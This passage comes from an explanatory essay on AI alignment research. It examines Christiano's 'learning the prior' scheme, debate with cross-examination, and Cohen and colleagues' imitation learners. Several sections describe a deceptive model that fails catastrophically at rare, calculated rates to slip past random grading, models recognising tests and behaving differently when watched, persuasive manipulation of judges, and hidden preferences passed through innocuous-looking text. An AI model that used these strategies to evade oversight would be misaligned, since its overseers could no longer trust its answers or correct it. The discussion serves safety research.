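Prior(Z), read as the probability that every claim in Z is true, is a fragile judgement. The protocol might work better with a comparison between two versions of Z. If one is more plausible than the other by 200 bits, and the difference comes from thousands of small advantages, a few misjudgements won't reverse the order, just as a few bad studies won't reverse the conclusion about the drug. But the comparison is still fragile if the difference comes from a single hidden contradiction.

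A failure of stability makes the method less useful, but it doesn't make a false argument win. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can still hold a dishonest one to a low average score. The proof of this has several limits, however:

- It shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find the estimator some other way.
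- The estimator has to give a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. There are four combinations for two subclaims and 1,024 for ten, and the bound on his computation grows faster still, so the number of subclaims must stay small.
- The proof treats the person's judgement in the last round as correct. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of claim, debate will reproduce the mistake.

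Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the main theorem of the paper's first version. The paper leaves experiments with language models to later work, so it is unknown how often real arguments are stable.

### Questioning copies of the network

The *cross-examination* rule was introduced to deal with ambiguity in debates. Barnes gave Filan an example from a physics debate about melting icebergs, in which a debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air bubble inside it, whichever suited that part of his argument. Under the new rule, the judge's system saves a copy of the debater when he makes a statement, and his opponent can later ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy isn't told which part of the argument is under discussion, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it answers at random,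 the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradictory answers.

Irving at first thought learning the prior might turn into debate with this rule added. If Z is the network's weights, there is no separate text to judge, and debaters can already question the network.

By the end of his notes Irving only half believed this, because a single debate can't check whether the network's probabilities add up. He imagined a loop of statements too long for any one argument to go all the way round. A dishonest network could claim that whichever part was under discussion was highly probable. In a simpler case, suppose a government will build a single hospital in one of 100 towns, and a network gives each town a probability of 0.05 when asked about it. A debate that covers four towns wouldn't reveal a problem, but the probabilities for all 100 add up to 5 instead of 1. Irving thought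 that learning the prior, if it worked, would have to include some way of estimating such totals by sampling. Here, asking about 20 towns at random would be enough, since their average multiplied by 100 is 5. Sampling would work much less well if the excess were concentrated in a few statements out of millions.

Irving gave another example, based on a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen. He assumed for the sake of argument that Cowen was right that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. A network could recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another. If both questions came up in one debate, an opponent could go back and ask a copy of the network how strongly supply responds, but if they came up in separate debates, nobody would notice the conflict. Irving thought learning the prior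 might catch conflicts like this.

Hubinger suggested getting part of the way there by changing the rules of debate. A debater could point out that its opponent's answer is inconsistent with what the opponent would have said on another question. He called this cross-examining the "zeroth debater", meaning the model as it was before it saw the question. This change would catch the conflict over supply, which takes two answers to demonstrate. It wouldn't help if the inconsistency were spread over so many answers that no short summary could show it to a person. Hubinger acknowledged that his own proposal for training models, *AI safety via market making*, also depends on such summaries, and that this is very similar to a version of the n-way assumption.

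## Does the network that imitates people bring its own prior back in?

Even if people could trust Z* completely, the imitator f would still answer most of the questions in D*, and f has its own inductive bias. ESRogs, a reader of Christiano's post who raised this objection, called it the same problem "at one remove". ESRogs also wondered about going a step further and training a network to predict what a person would predict that a person would predict.

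After Christiano's reply about random sampling, ESRogs concluded that a strange prior matters only when training and test questions come from different pools. This conclusion is slightly too strong. Another commenter, wangscarpet, pointed out that two networks with different architectures would almost surely disagree about some of the remaining questions even after training on identical human answers, and only their architectures could explain the difference. A third commenter asked whether an image classifier built this way would still be open to *adversarial examples*, pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no change but a network mislabels them. Christiano said it would, because ordinary classifiers already imitate human labels and have the same weakness.

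The objection also applies to the models that help people consult a large Z. jon_crescent asked whether a model trained to help with questions in D would then be used on questions in D*, which would bring back the generalization from one set to the other that the scheme is meant to avoid. Christiano answered that the helpers, like f, should train on questions from both sets, or separately on each.

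### Failures too rare to show up

Kokotajlo's objection, which came up earlier as a limit of random checks, is more serious when the failure is deliberate. People grade N answers, and the network then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. The network can't tell which questions people will grade. But it could follow a policy of giving a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) to every question, wherever it comes from. It passes all N checks with probability

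(1 − 1/(10N))^N ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90,

and it fails at least once in the next 10N answers with probability 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. The chance that it does both is about 57 per cent.

The most damaging failure rate is about one in 4.2N answers, rather than one in 10N. A network that fails more often is more likely to be caught, but also more likely to do harm if it passes the checks. At one failure in 4.2N, it has a 72 per cent chance of passing the checks and then failing. The risk is higher still if the failure is tied to a particular question. If f goes wrong on exactly one question in the pool of 11N, a random sample of N misses that question ten times in eleven, and f is then certain to give the bad answer.

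| Answers people grade, for each answer they don't | Random failures at the most damaging rate | Failure on one question in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 91% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1% |

The percentages are the chance that f passes every check and then fails at least once. Grading can push the risk as low as anyone likes, but in the last row people answer 100 questions themselves to save answering one. (Where no single error is catastrophic, none of this matters much, because people can keep grading samples during use and retrain the network when they find a fault.)

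Hubinger agreed with Kokotajlo. Hubinger thought random samples from D* help a lot, because they make the network's behaviour correct in the limit of endless data. But with finite data, training can still find a deceptive model that betrays people a small percentage of the time.

Christiano admitted that assuming "neural nets are fine" had skipped over these issues, but he thought the scheme still changed the problem for the better. Without Z*, people can't tell whether an answer in D* is good. With it, a labeller can see that "greyhound" is the wrong answer for a husky on grass. Engineers can then use *adversarial training*, searching for questions that make the network fail and training it on them. Christiano wanted to reduce the problem to robustness, meaning good behaviour on rare and unusual inputs as well as typical ones, which some generalisation of adversarial training might solve.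 He counted the change in questions that happens in practice between training and use as part of the same problem.

So the scheme needs a solution to robustness, and adversarial training may not be one, because it can remove only the failures that someone manages to trigger. It can't fix Hubinger's example of a model that fails only when it is given the factors of a huge number, since the engineers can't produce those factors.

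Rare errors are also more dangerous in the networks that help choose Z than in the one that gives the final answers. Suppose the network that imitates people's judgements of plausibility badly overrates one candidate in a million. People who check 10,000 random candidates have a 99 per cent chance of missing the error. But a search that scores ten million candidates will meet about ten overrated ones, and it keeps whichever candidate scores highest. The scheme collects human judgements of new candidates as the search proceeds, but these help only if people judge those ten before the search settles on one.

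### Agents inside the imitator

Shah raised a more basic doubt about the scheme in his newsletter. Rewarding f for answering as people would gives it an incentive to generalise as they do, but doesn't ensure that it will, since a treacherous system that wanted power would give the same answers.

Such a system might cause harm before people relied on it. In a comment on Christiano's post, Ofer suggested that with enough training, the problems with the universal prior could appear during training on iid examples. For instance, a hypothesis might run a computation that exploits a flaw in the software that trains the network. Random sampling doesn't protect against this, because the harm doesn't come through an answer that somebody could grade.

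Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, find such stories implausible. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be imitating people extremely badly, and training strongly favours good imitation.

Cohen and Hutter then consider how a part of the imitator might escape. Suppose it contains a subroutine that chooses what to compute next, with the goal of predicting a person accurately. The subroutine needs a model of what its choices do, and they consider two. In the simpler model, choices affect only the present computation, and nothing matters after the prediction is finished. In the other, the computation runs on a machine on Earth, and some choices could leak out and affect the world. Both models fit everything that has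 happened so far, because engineers build computers so that programs don't leak by accident. But the second model needs an extra rule for how every possible choice, including those never made, would affect the physical machine. The subroutine needs knowledge of the Earth to predict people, but that knowledge doesn't supply the rule, because it covers only the choices actually made. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the subroutine would use the simpler model and have no reason to look for a leak.

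The argument is persuasive for an agent that knows its situation only through the effects of its own past choices. It is less persuasive for a network trained on descriptions of how computers run networks and how attackers break into them, because the extra rule might be a short addition to what the network already represents. An agent that does harm through its answers doesn't need a leak. Kokotajlo's numbers are a problem for the appeal to good imitation in that case, because an imitator that fails once in 10N answers usually can't be distinguished from a person on N samples.

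Chantiel, a later commenter, asked how anyone could learn a prior known to be safe when the learning starts from one that may not be. Networks imitate the human judgements that select Z, and an agent that could influence those networks would want the new prior to favour it too. Chantiel could think of only two ways to avoid this. The learner might be too limited to manipulate the new prior, or people might have tools good enough to verify that the prior is safe, although the agent would then try to make an unsafe prior pass those checks.

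### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, offer another way out for the imitation step. Their learner keeps many hypotheses about the person it imitates, whom they call the *demonstrator*, and she remains on call for as long as it runs. It starts with a finite or countable list of hypotheses, each with a prior weight, and does the following at every step:

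1. It updates the weights by Bayes's rule, using only the answers that the demonstrator gave herself.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, where α is a very small number.
3. For each possible answer, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns, and it gives the answer with that probability.
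4. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 if the hypotheses disagree. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the demonstrator and uses her answer.

Suppose the learner has kept an honest hypothesis and a treacherous one, which have agreed on every question so far. On the next question, the honest one assigns probability 0.98 to a safe answer and 0.02 to a harmful one, while the treacherous one does the reverse. The lowest probability for each answer is 0.02, so the learner asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability, 0.96. If she gives the safe answer, as she almost certainly will, that one answer lowers the odds of the treacherous hypothesis against the honest one by a factor of 49.

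The protection follows from step 3. As long as the correct hypothesis is among those kept, the learner's probability of giving any answer by itself is never higher than the demonstrator's probability of giving it. If θ is the probability of asking her, her replies add θ times her probability for that answer, so the total is at most (1 + θ) times hers. An answer that she would give once in a billion times therefore comes out at most twice in a billion. A network that follows Kokotajlo's policy has no such limit. The result also doesn't require random sampling, so the questions may change in any way over time, even in response to earlier answers.

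Let w be the prior weight of the correct hypothesis and |A| the number of possible answers. Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct hypothesis stays among those kept for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also bound how often the learner asks for help:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over all steps, however many there are. The total is finite, so θ has to shrink towards zero, although the learner may never stop asking altogether. A further theorem concerns whole courses of events. If something would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator always acting, it also stays unlikely with the learner acting, provided that the world doesn't treat an action differently according to who chose it. This bound weakens as the number of steps grows.

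Cohen and colleagues' test case is a travel agent with three clients. For each restaurant recommendation, she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. Her probability of saying yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the choice and the client, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses about her. A client quits after collecting strong enough evidence that the recommendations follow the wrong probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with α set at 10^−14, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. About three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations.

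The theorem guarantees far less than this. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of θ³ in this example is about 2 × 10^50. The sum could not exceed that in any run of realistic length, even if the learner asked every time. Cohen and colleagues call the steep dependence on w a weakness and suggest that the learner begin with a period of constant asking, which would usually raise the weight of the correct hypothesis before the analysis starts.

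They also acknowledge assuming that the list contains the demonstrator exactly, an assumption statisticians call *realizability*. No computer model of a person will match her perfectly. They think the learner will plausibly cause few bad events if the closest hypothesis on the list rarely causes them, but they haven't proved it.

The choice of prior still matters because it determines how small α must be. In the invented example, the agent needed fewer bits than the direct hypothesis to predict the data, and it got 2^200 times the weight. For the learner to keep an honest hypothesis at that disadvantage, α must be below 2^−200, and the bound on how much the learner asks, which contains α^(−3), is then more than 2^600. The learner can therefore, in principle, start from a prior that favours malign hypotheses and still imitate safely, which answers Chantiel's question. But the guarantee weakens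 as the prior gets worse, so people would first want a better prior, which Christiano's scheme was supposed to provide.

### Does ordinary training work like this?

Hubinger liked the result because the learner can only act in ways the correct hypothesis allows, but he doubted that it would carry over to real training. Cohen and colleagues' learner compares many hypotheses, whereas gradient descent ends with one. Hubinger expected training to keep ending with one however much computing power people had, because they would always get better results from a more efficient method than Bayesian updating. He thought ordinary training was closer to picking the single most probable hypothesis, and he saw no easy way to get the top few out of it.

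Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed training several networks from different random starting points and asking for help when they disagree. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and that the evidence pointed to even less variation in larger networks. If the inductive bias favours a deceptive network, ten training runs may produce ten deceptive networks. These might still disagree at the moment of betrayal if different aims led them to different harmful answers, but that is a guess the theorem doesn't cover.

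Kosoy also suggested training one network on an enormous variety of artificial prediction problems. It would earn a reward for accurate predictions, lose heavily on bad ones, and get nothing for declining to predict. If the real world resembles a random draw from those problems, the network cannot tell training from use. She added that ruling out random failures takes a lot of testing, but not an impossible amount, since n times as much testing as use reduces the risk to the order of 1/n. (The table above shows the same pattern.) Hubinger accepted that random betrayal might be manageable, but he was more worried about betrayal triggered by some sign that training is over. He argued that a competitive system would have to use text from the internet, which would reveal the year, or whether anyone had factorised RSA-2048. They eventually traced their disagreement to whether the real world resembles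 a draw from the training problems.

### Can a network tell a graded question from a live one?

The network can't bring its own prior back in if people pick the graded questions at random from a finished list, as they do in Christiano's scheme. But a system in daily use receives questions that nobody had written when training ended. They are about new events and come from users with their own concerns, not from people designing a test.

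Recent models are fairly good at spotting such differences. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of safety and capability tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's series scored highest.

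Part of this may not come from an ability to recognise tests. Li and colleagues found that which model had written the replies accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed. They also asked the models directly, which they treat as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, and they assumed that the models answered honestly. But models also appear to register the difference without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, and for every model a classifier on at least one layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

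AUROC is a poor guide to the danger because it is an average. A treacherous model could behave well whenever it was in doubt and misbehave only on the few questions it was nearly certain were real, so the danger depends on whether any such questions exist. A model with an AUROC of 0.76 might have many of them, and one with 0.89 might have none.

Whether models act on what they recognise is a separate question, and there is some evidence that they do. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models that reason explicitly about being tested can take fewer covert actions in tests for scheming, and removing this reasoning can make covert actions more frequent. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on such tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced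 such suspicions rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training.

Other results point to a smaller effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models that looked for a *compliance gap*, a difference in how often a model goes along with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. Only five had a gap above 1 per cent. The paper also cites a finding that the evaluation awareness models put into words has little effect on their behaviour. A gap under 1 per cent is reassuring about typical behaviour, but Kokotajlo's policy with N at 10,000 differs from good behaviour in only one answer in 100,000, which a study of this kind would not detect.

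Developers have started to check how realistic their own tests are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested when responding to safety evaluations and to real prompts. The rates were about the same, except on one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

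Engineers could instead take test questions from real use, which is close to what the scheme requires of D*. Li and colleagues examined an OpenAI method that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write its own. The earlier model's replies remain in the rest of the conversation, and traces of its style persisted even when the researchers regenerated several messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family, which developers can collect only once a model from that family is in use. Grading a random sample of live questions would fully restore the match between test questions and real use, because the network couldn't tell which questions people would check later, but the checks would come after it had already answered.

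## Can the search settle on alien or manipulative background knowledge?

In the comments on her post, Barnes argued that if people can check any of the final network's answers, they need to worry only about rare or random failures, not about misleading answers to every question they couldn't have answered themselves. But people use Z* to make those checks. If Z* includes the claim that huskies are always on snow, a checker will approve when the network calls a husky on grass a greyhound. A network that imitates people perfectly would make the same mistake throughout D*.

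The scheme does well against the simulated civilisations that worried Christiano in Solomonoff induction. Those hypotheses get their weight from being short programs, which Prior(Z) does not favour. A Z about simulated civilisations has to make its claims in a form people can read, and most people would find them far-fetched as an explanation of dog breeds or election results.

Such a Z would also be useless to the labellers. Suppose a guidebook contains only the claim that the inhabitants of another universe choose the labels and want them to be right. A labeller can't simulate that universe, so she still can't tell a husky from a greyhound, and the guidebook fits D no better than guessing. If it also lists the inhabitants' conclusions, such as that huskies look like wolves, it fits well. But a guidebook that lists the same conclusions without mentioning the inhabitants fits equally well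 and sounds far more plausible, so it gets the higher score.

Any plan to misbehave would also have to be written in Z. Z can produce a wrong answer on D* only if it contains something that leads a person to give that answer, such as an instruction to call greyhounds huskies from June onwards. Anyone would notice that in a guidebook of a few pages, but if Z is as long as a library, somebody has to find it. Christiano gave that job to the debaters who argue about Prior(Z).

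### How long a low prior lasts

This defence relies on people's low opinion of a far-fetched Z, and that opinion is worth only a fixed number of bits. Let Δ be the number of bits by which a readable Z leads an alien one on log Prior(Z). Let ε be the average number of bits by which the alien Z predicts each example in D better. After n examples the alien Z has made up nε bits, so it takes the lead when

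n > Δ/ε.

(With natural logarithms the unit is the nat instead of the bit, and the ratio is the same.)

Suppose people find the alien Z 2^100 (about 10^30) times less plausible than the readable Z. Labellers give the right answer an average probability of 0.9006 with the alien Z and 0.9 with the readable one. That difference is about 0.001 bits per example, too small for anyone to notice, but it outweighs the alien Z's lower plausibility after roughly 100,000 examples. Christiano had in mind a D with billions of examples.

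| Penalty for the alien Z (Δ) | Examples needed if ε = 0.1 bits | If ε = 0.001 bits | If ε = 0.00001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits (one in a million) | 200 | 20,000 | 2 million |
| 100 bits (one in 10^30) | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 10,000 bits | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |

Stricter judges would not help much. A penalty of 10,000 bits corresponds to the probability of guessing 10,000 coin flips in a row, and nobody is that sure a single claim is false. A penalty that large arises only when Z contains thousands of arbitrary details and people penalize each one a little. So the readable Z is safe only if ε is zero or nearly zero once the search has improved Z as far as it can.

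Barnes gave Filan one reason to expect a larger ε. If the training data contain mistakes or quirks, an agent that reasons about the training process will predict them where an honest model of the world would not. Suppose a contractor labelled every malamute in D as a husky, and malamutes are one photograph in a thousand. For a malamute, the honest guidebook leads a labeller to give "husky" a probability of 0.02, while a Z that describes how the labels were produced leads her to give it 0.9. This Z gains 5.5 bits on each malamute, or 0.0055 bits per photograph, which offsets a 100-bit deficit after about 18,000 photographs.

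An honest guidebook can get the same advantage by adding the true and quite plausible sentence that the contractor mixes up malamutes and huskies. This takes a few bits and brings ε back to zero. But labellers must then distinguish a dog's actual breed from the contractor's label, because the search scores them on his label, while on D* people want to know the breed.

The same confusion is more serious if D consists of answers from human experts. "The recorded answer is whatever the expert believed" is true and predicts D extremely well, so nobody would give it a low prior. If labellers also predict what an expert would write for D*, the scheme returns the human-like answers that Barnes wanted to get beyond. The prior can't prevent this, so the instructions must tell labellers not to do it.

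An alien Z could also have an advantage if D contains patterns too faint or intricate for anyone to put into words. A story about another civilisation again wouldn't help a labeller who can't consult its members. She would need something she can run, such as a program or network that outputs predictions. So an alien Z with a real advantage would probably amount to an instruction to trust a machine.

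### Trusting the big network

With the invented figures used earlier, Barnes's example of such an instruction, to copy the output of a big neural network, overtook a readable guidebook at the 97th example. The instruction doesn't mention aliens, but following it would let the network's inductive bias determine the answers on D*. If the network contains an agent, the agent's aims would determine them too.

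Barnes hoped that a Z explaining the network's structure would score higher than this one. But if Prior(Z) is the probability that everything in Z is true, adding an explanation can only lower it. For example, "this network's answers are right, and it reaches them by detecting ears, tails and coats" can't be more probable than "this network's answers are right", because the second statement is true whenever the first is. Both statements lead to the same answers on D, so the search should prefer the one without the explanation.

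The hope survives if people treat the explanation as evidence about the network rather than as another claim to doubt. People could, in principle, check how a particular network computes its output. Someone who has no idea what goes on inside might give it a one in a million chance of being right about huskies on grass. If she then traces the output back to ears, tail and coat, she might say one in ten. If she traces it back to snow, she would say less than one in a million.

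But the search will also find networks that nobody has explained, and one of these may fit D slightly better than the explained network. By the figures above, the explained network leads by a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 bits. Over a billion examples, it loses that lead if the other network fits better by more than about 0.00000002 bits per example, so ordinary distrust of unexplained networks is far too weak to keep the explained one ahead.

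People could make the penalty much larger by counting the network's size against it. If they regarded each of a billion 16-bit parameters as an arbitrary choice, any particular network would start 16 billion bits behind. Gaining 0.14 bits per example, as in the earlier illustration, it would need more than 100 billion examples to catch up. But an explained network of the same size would get the same penalty, so it would also lose to a short guidebook.

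Engineers may therefore have to exclude unexplained networks by a rule instead of relying on people's ratings. The rule would be awkward to write, because *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* presents the freedom to leave some parts as black boxes as an advantage of labelled networks. The blind labeller, for example, needs an ear detector that she can't follow from pixel to pixel. A sensible rule might forbid an opaque part that gives the final answer but allow one that does a small job people can test separately, as they could test the ear detector on photographs of ears from many sources. The rule would also have to cover opaque parts that fall between these two cases.

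### Background knowledge that persuades

So far, Δ has stood for people's honest opinion of a Z. But the search keeps the candidates that people rate highly, so it also rewards anything that raises a rating without making Z more believable on reflection. The data partly limit this, because a Z loses points for each wrong answer it leads labellers to give on D. But the true answers don't affect Prior(Z), and D* has no true answers to check against.

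Suppose all the photographs in D date from winter. A guidebook might say that huskies shed their coats in June and then look like greyhounds. This claim changes no answer in D. If people find a guidebook that covers all seasons more authoritative than one that doesn't, the claim raises the score, and labellers get every summer husky in D* wrong. An ordinary search isn't biased towards false claims, so it would make such mistakes only by accident. A capable model that proposed candidates, as in Christiano's version, could include false claims deliberately if it had aims of its own.

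Filan asked Barnes about the corresponding worry for debate, that very capable models might find arguments that wrongly convince people. She agreed that this was a problem. She thought the troubles people think of first were relatively fixable, but she wasn't confident that everything would be fine. Her suggestions included monitors who look out for anything fishy, a ban on political argument and certain kinds of rhetoric, and separate debates about whether a claim relies on dubious persuasion. She also suggested optimising only mildly, since the most persuasive argument probably exploits some bug in people. For Z, mild optimisation would mean accepting a good candidate instead of searching for the highest-scoring one, which would lose some accuracy.

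Barnes also worried that a debater might persuade judges to stop following their instructions. In an example she called silly, a debater tells judges that they will suffer horribly unless they pick its answer. A milder version occurs in American policy debate, where a team may argue that the judges have a moral duty to vote for it, whatever the facts. The equivalent in a guidebook would be a preface about the good a high rating would do. Barnes hoped that limits on statement length, along with other checks, would prevent this. She wanted researchers to test whether people can follow instructions while something tries to talk them out of it.

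There is now good evidence about how persuasive AI systems are, though it comes from a different setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had three weeks' notice moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

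The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. In a later experiment, the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, and it did no better than debaters who had by then been coached. This partly supports Barnes's hope about short statements, but the limited AI was still as persuasive as the best human persuaders, who moved opinion by almost ten points.

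The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

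These results matter because adding claims to Z should lower Prior(Z). If unrelated claims each have a probability of 0.95, then 12 of them are all true with probability 0.54, and 37 with probability 0.15. If people react to a long Z as they reacted to long messages in these experiments, they will rate it higher as it grows.

The comparison isn't exact, because Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about a policy, and having more reasons for a policy is a legitimate ground for supporting it. Nobody in the conversation pointed out false claims, whereas a debater could do that for people judging Z. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But such fading would help little here, because the search uses the rating people give at the time.

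Persuasion helps an alien Z by shrinking Δ. If it makes a claim that deserves odds of one in 10^30 sound like one in a thousand, Δ falls from about 100 bits to 10, and the alien Z needs only a tenth as many examples to score higher than its rival.

### Information that readers can't see

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, suggested that Z might carry information no reader would notice. The engineers optimise Z and f together, so a large Z might come to contain patterns that act directly on f and give it background knowledge in a form quite unlike human writing. Requiring Z to resemble ordinary text would sharply limit this hidden information. But Steiner thought some would still get through, because a check strict enough to keep out all of it would also stop Z from containing more than people already know.

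Even if the amount of information hidden in Z's phrasing is limited, it could be considerable. Suppose Z has a million words in sentences of about 20 words, and each sentence can be phrased in two equally good ways. The choices of phrasing can then carry 50,000 bits, or about three pages of plain text, without changing what Z says.

Christiano gave the same reply as he did for knowledge stored in f. He argued that Z serves only to help a person predict, and that training would penalise f for responding to a pattern the person couldn't read.

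This answer works for the end of training but leaves a gap during it, because the search relies on f rather than on people's own judgements. Suppose the words "rather large" in the husky entry make f more confident about huskies than any labeller would be. The score on D goes up, and the search keeps the words until people judge that candidate and f trains on their judgements. A Z full of such phrases would be an adversarial example for f. It would also be the worst case for the formula, because readers would see nothing odd in it, so Δ would be zero and the smallest advantage would be enough for the search to prefer it.

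Since 2025, researchers have found that text which looks empty to people can change how a model behaves. Alex Cloud and colleagues named the effect *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works and repeat it on openly available models:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves some animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
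2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 of them. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts and collecting 100 answers to each.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open models they tried, it appeared for only a few animals.

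Nief and colleagues found the effect for more animals, but found it fragile. One of their models named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 97.9 per cent of answers when the question followed the same standing instruction ("You are ChatGPT…") as the numbers had. With no standing instruction before the question, the figure was 13 per cent. The effect also depended on *LoRA*, a low-compute training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

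They concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. But they tried only some of the possible settings, and they couldn't examine the OpenAI service where Cloud and colleagues had found the most consistent effects, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training method. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found similar variation in models that handle images as well as text, with the strength of the effect varying with the preference, the model and how the teacher generated its numbers.

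Lists of numbers are unlike anything people would put in Z. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes a closer case, in which the teacher paraphrases ordinary sentences. The researchers filtered out keywords and had another model check that each paraphrase was faithful, but students still picked up the teacher's preference. When a teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased sentences hostile to dolphins, its students came to favour dolphins. A reader checking each sentence for accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

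The teacher and the student may not need to be the same model. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), the original explanation of the effect requires both to start from the same parameters. But Draganov and colleagues later passed biases between different families of models through a dataset of concise answers, and none of the defences they tried reliably detected the biases in the data.

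All these students trained on text that a model had written. In the simplest version of Christiano's scheme, the networks train on people's answers, so the finding has little bearing on it. The amplified version is more vulnerable because models help to write Z and answer subquestions, and new models, which often share parameters with the old ones, train on the results. An early assistant could pass a preference on to later ones through text that every reader had approved. Engineers could have Z reworded before any model trains on it, but they would have to choose the rewriter carefully, since in the dolphin experiment the signal came from the rewriter. People could reword Z themselves if it were the length of a guidebook, but hardly if it were the size of a library.

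### Would people themselves believe in the simulators?

The defence at the start of this section relies on people finding hypotheses about simulators far-fetched, but some thoughtful people don't. They accept the *simulation argument* that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of people like us, most people like us live in simulations.

In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano called it absurd to conclude that the world is a rational agent's dream. He saw no reason for such an agent to give the real world a higher probability than the right prior does. One commenter thought his sense of absurdity was worthless as evidence, because natural selection had no information about the matter. Christiano replied that natural selection also put little pressure on mathematical or philosophical ability, yet people do better than chance at both.

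The same commenter suspected that even the right prior might favour the indirect route. The laws of physics may be simple, but the empty night sky suggests that specifying our place in the universe takes many bits. An agent that concentrated on places with observers could save those bits. If so, N, the number of bits needed for the direct hypothesis, is still well above A + Q, the number needed for the hypothesis that contains an agent.

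Another commenter suggested that the hypothesis seems absurd only because people have learned to distrust anything that sounds like a mystic or someone on drugs. Christiano answered that it wasn't absurd. He thought that the vast majority of people like us are in simulations if every person counts equally (leaving aside difficulties with infinite numbers), but that this was unclear under a more realistic weighting.

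Christiano found it absurd to argue that everybody should believe they are simulated because simulators are more likely than reality to produce realistic-looking worlds. The simulation argument relies instead on a more specific claim, that we are the kind of people somebody would want to simulate. The commenter was not persuaded and thought that weighting people by simplicity would still put most of them in simulations. Our time in history might also be just the sort that simulators would choose. Christiano called the subject a complicated mess and wondered whether he should have mentioned it.

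The scheme depends on what the judges believe. If a judge thinks there is a 0.3 probability that we are in a simulation, that hypothesis starts only 1.2 bits behind the hypothesis that we are not. This does no harm by itself, because a simulation that follows ordinary physics leads to the same forecasts. To change an answer about D*, Z would also have to include what the simulators want and when they will interfere. If the judge finds a thousand such stories equally credible and thinks at most one is true, none can have a probability above 0.0003.

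A story in which the simulators interfere next year predicts last year's data exactly as well as ordinary physics does. So ε is zero, and the story's weight relative to physics stays the same however large D is. Predictions on D* therefore use the weight people gave the story at the start. A weight of 0.0003 hardly affects a forecast of election results. It could affect a decision if, under the story, some action would bring an enormous reward, and no amount of data from D would correct a judge who had given the story too much weight.

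## Could the method keep up with a network trained directly on the data?

Even if the judges are sensible and the search returns a Z* that doesn't mislead them, the scheme could still fail by using too many resources or predicting too poorly. Christiano wants it to match an ordinary network trained on D in both respects.

### Why falling behind would be dangerous

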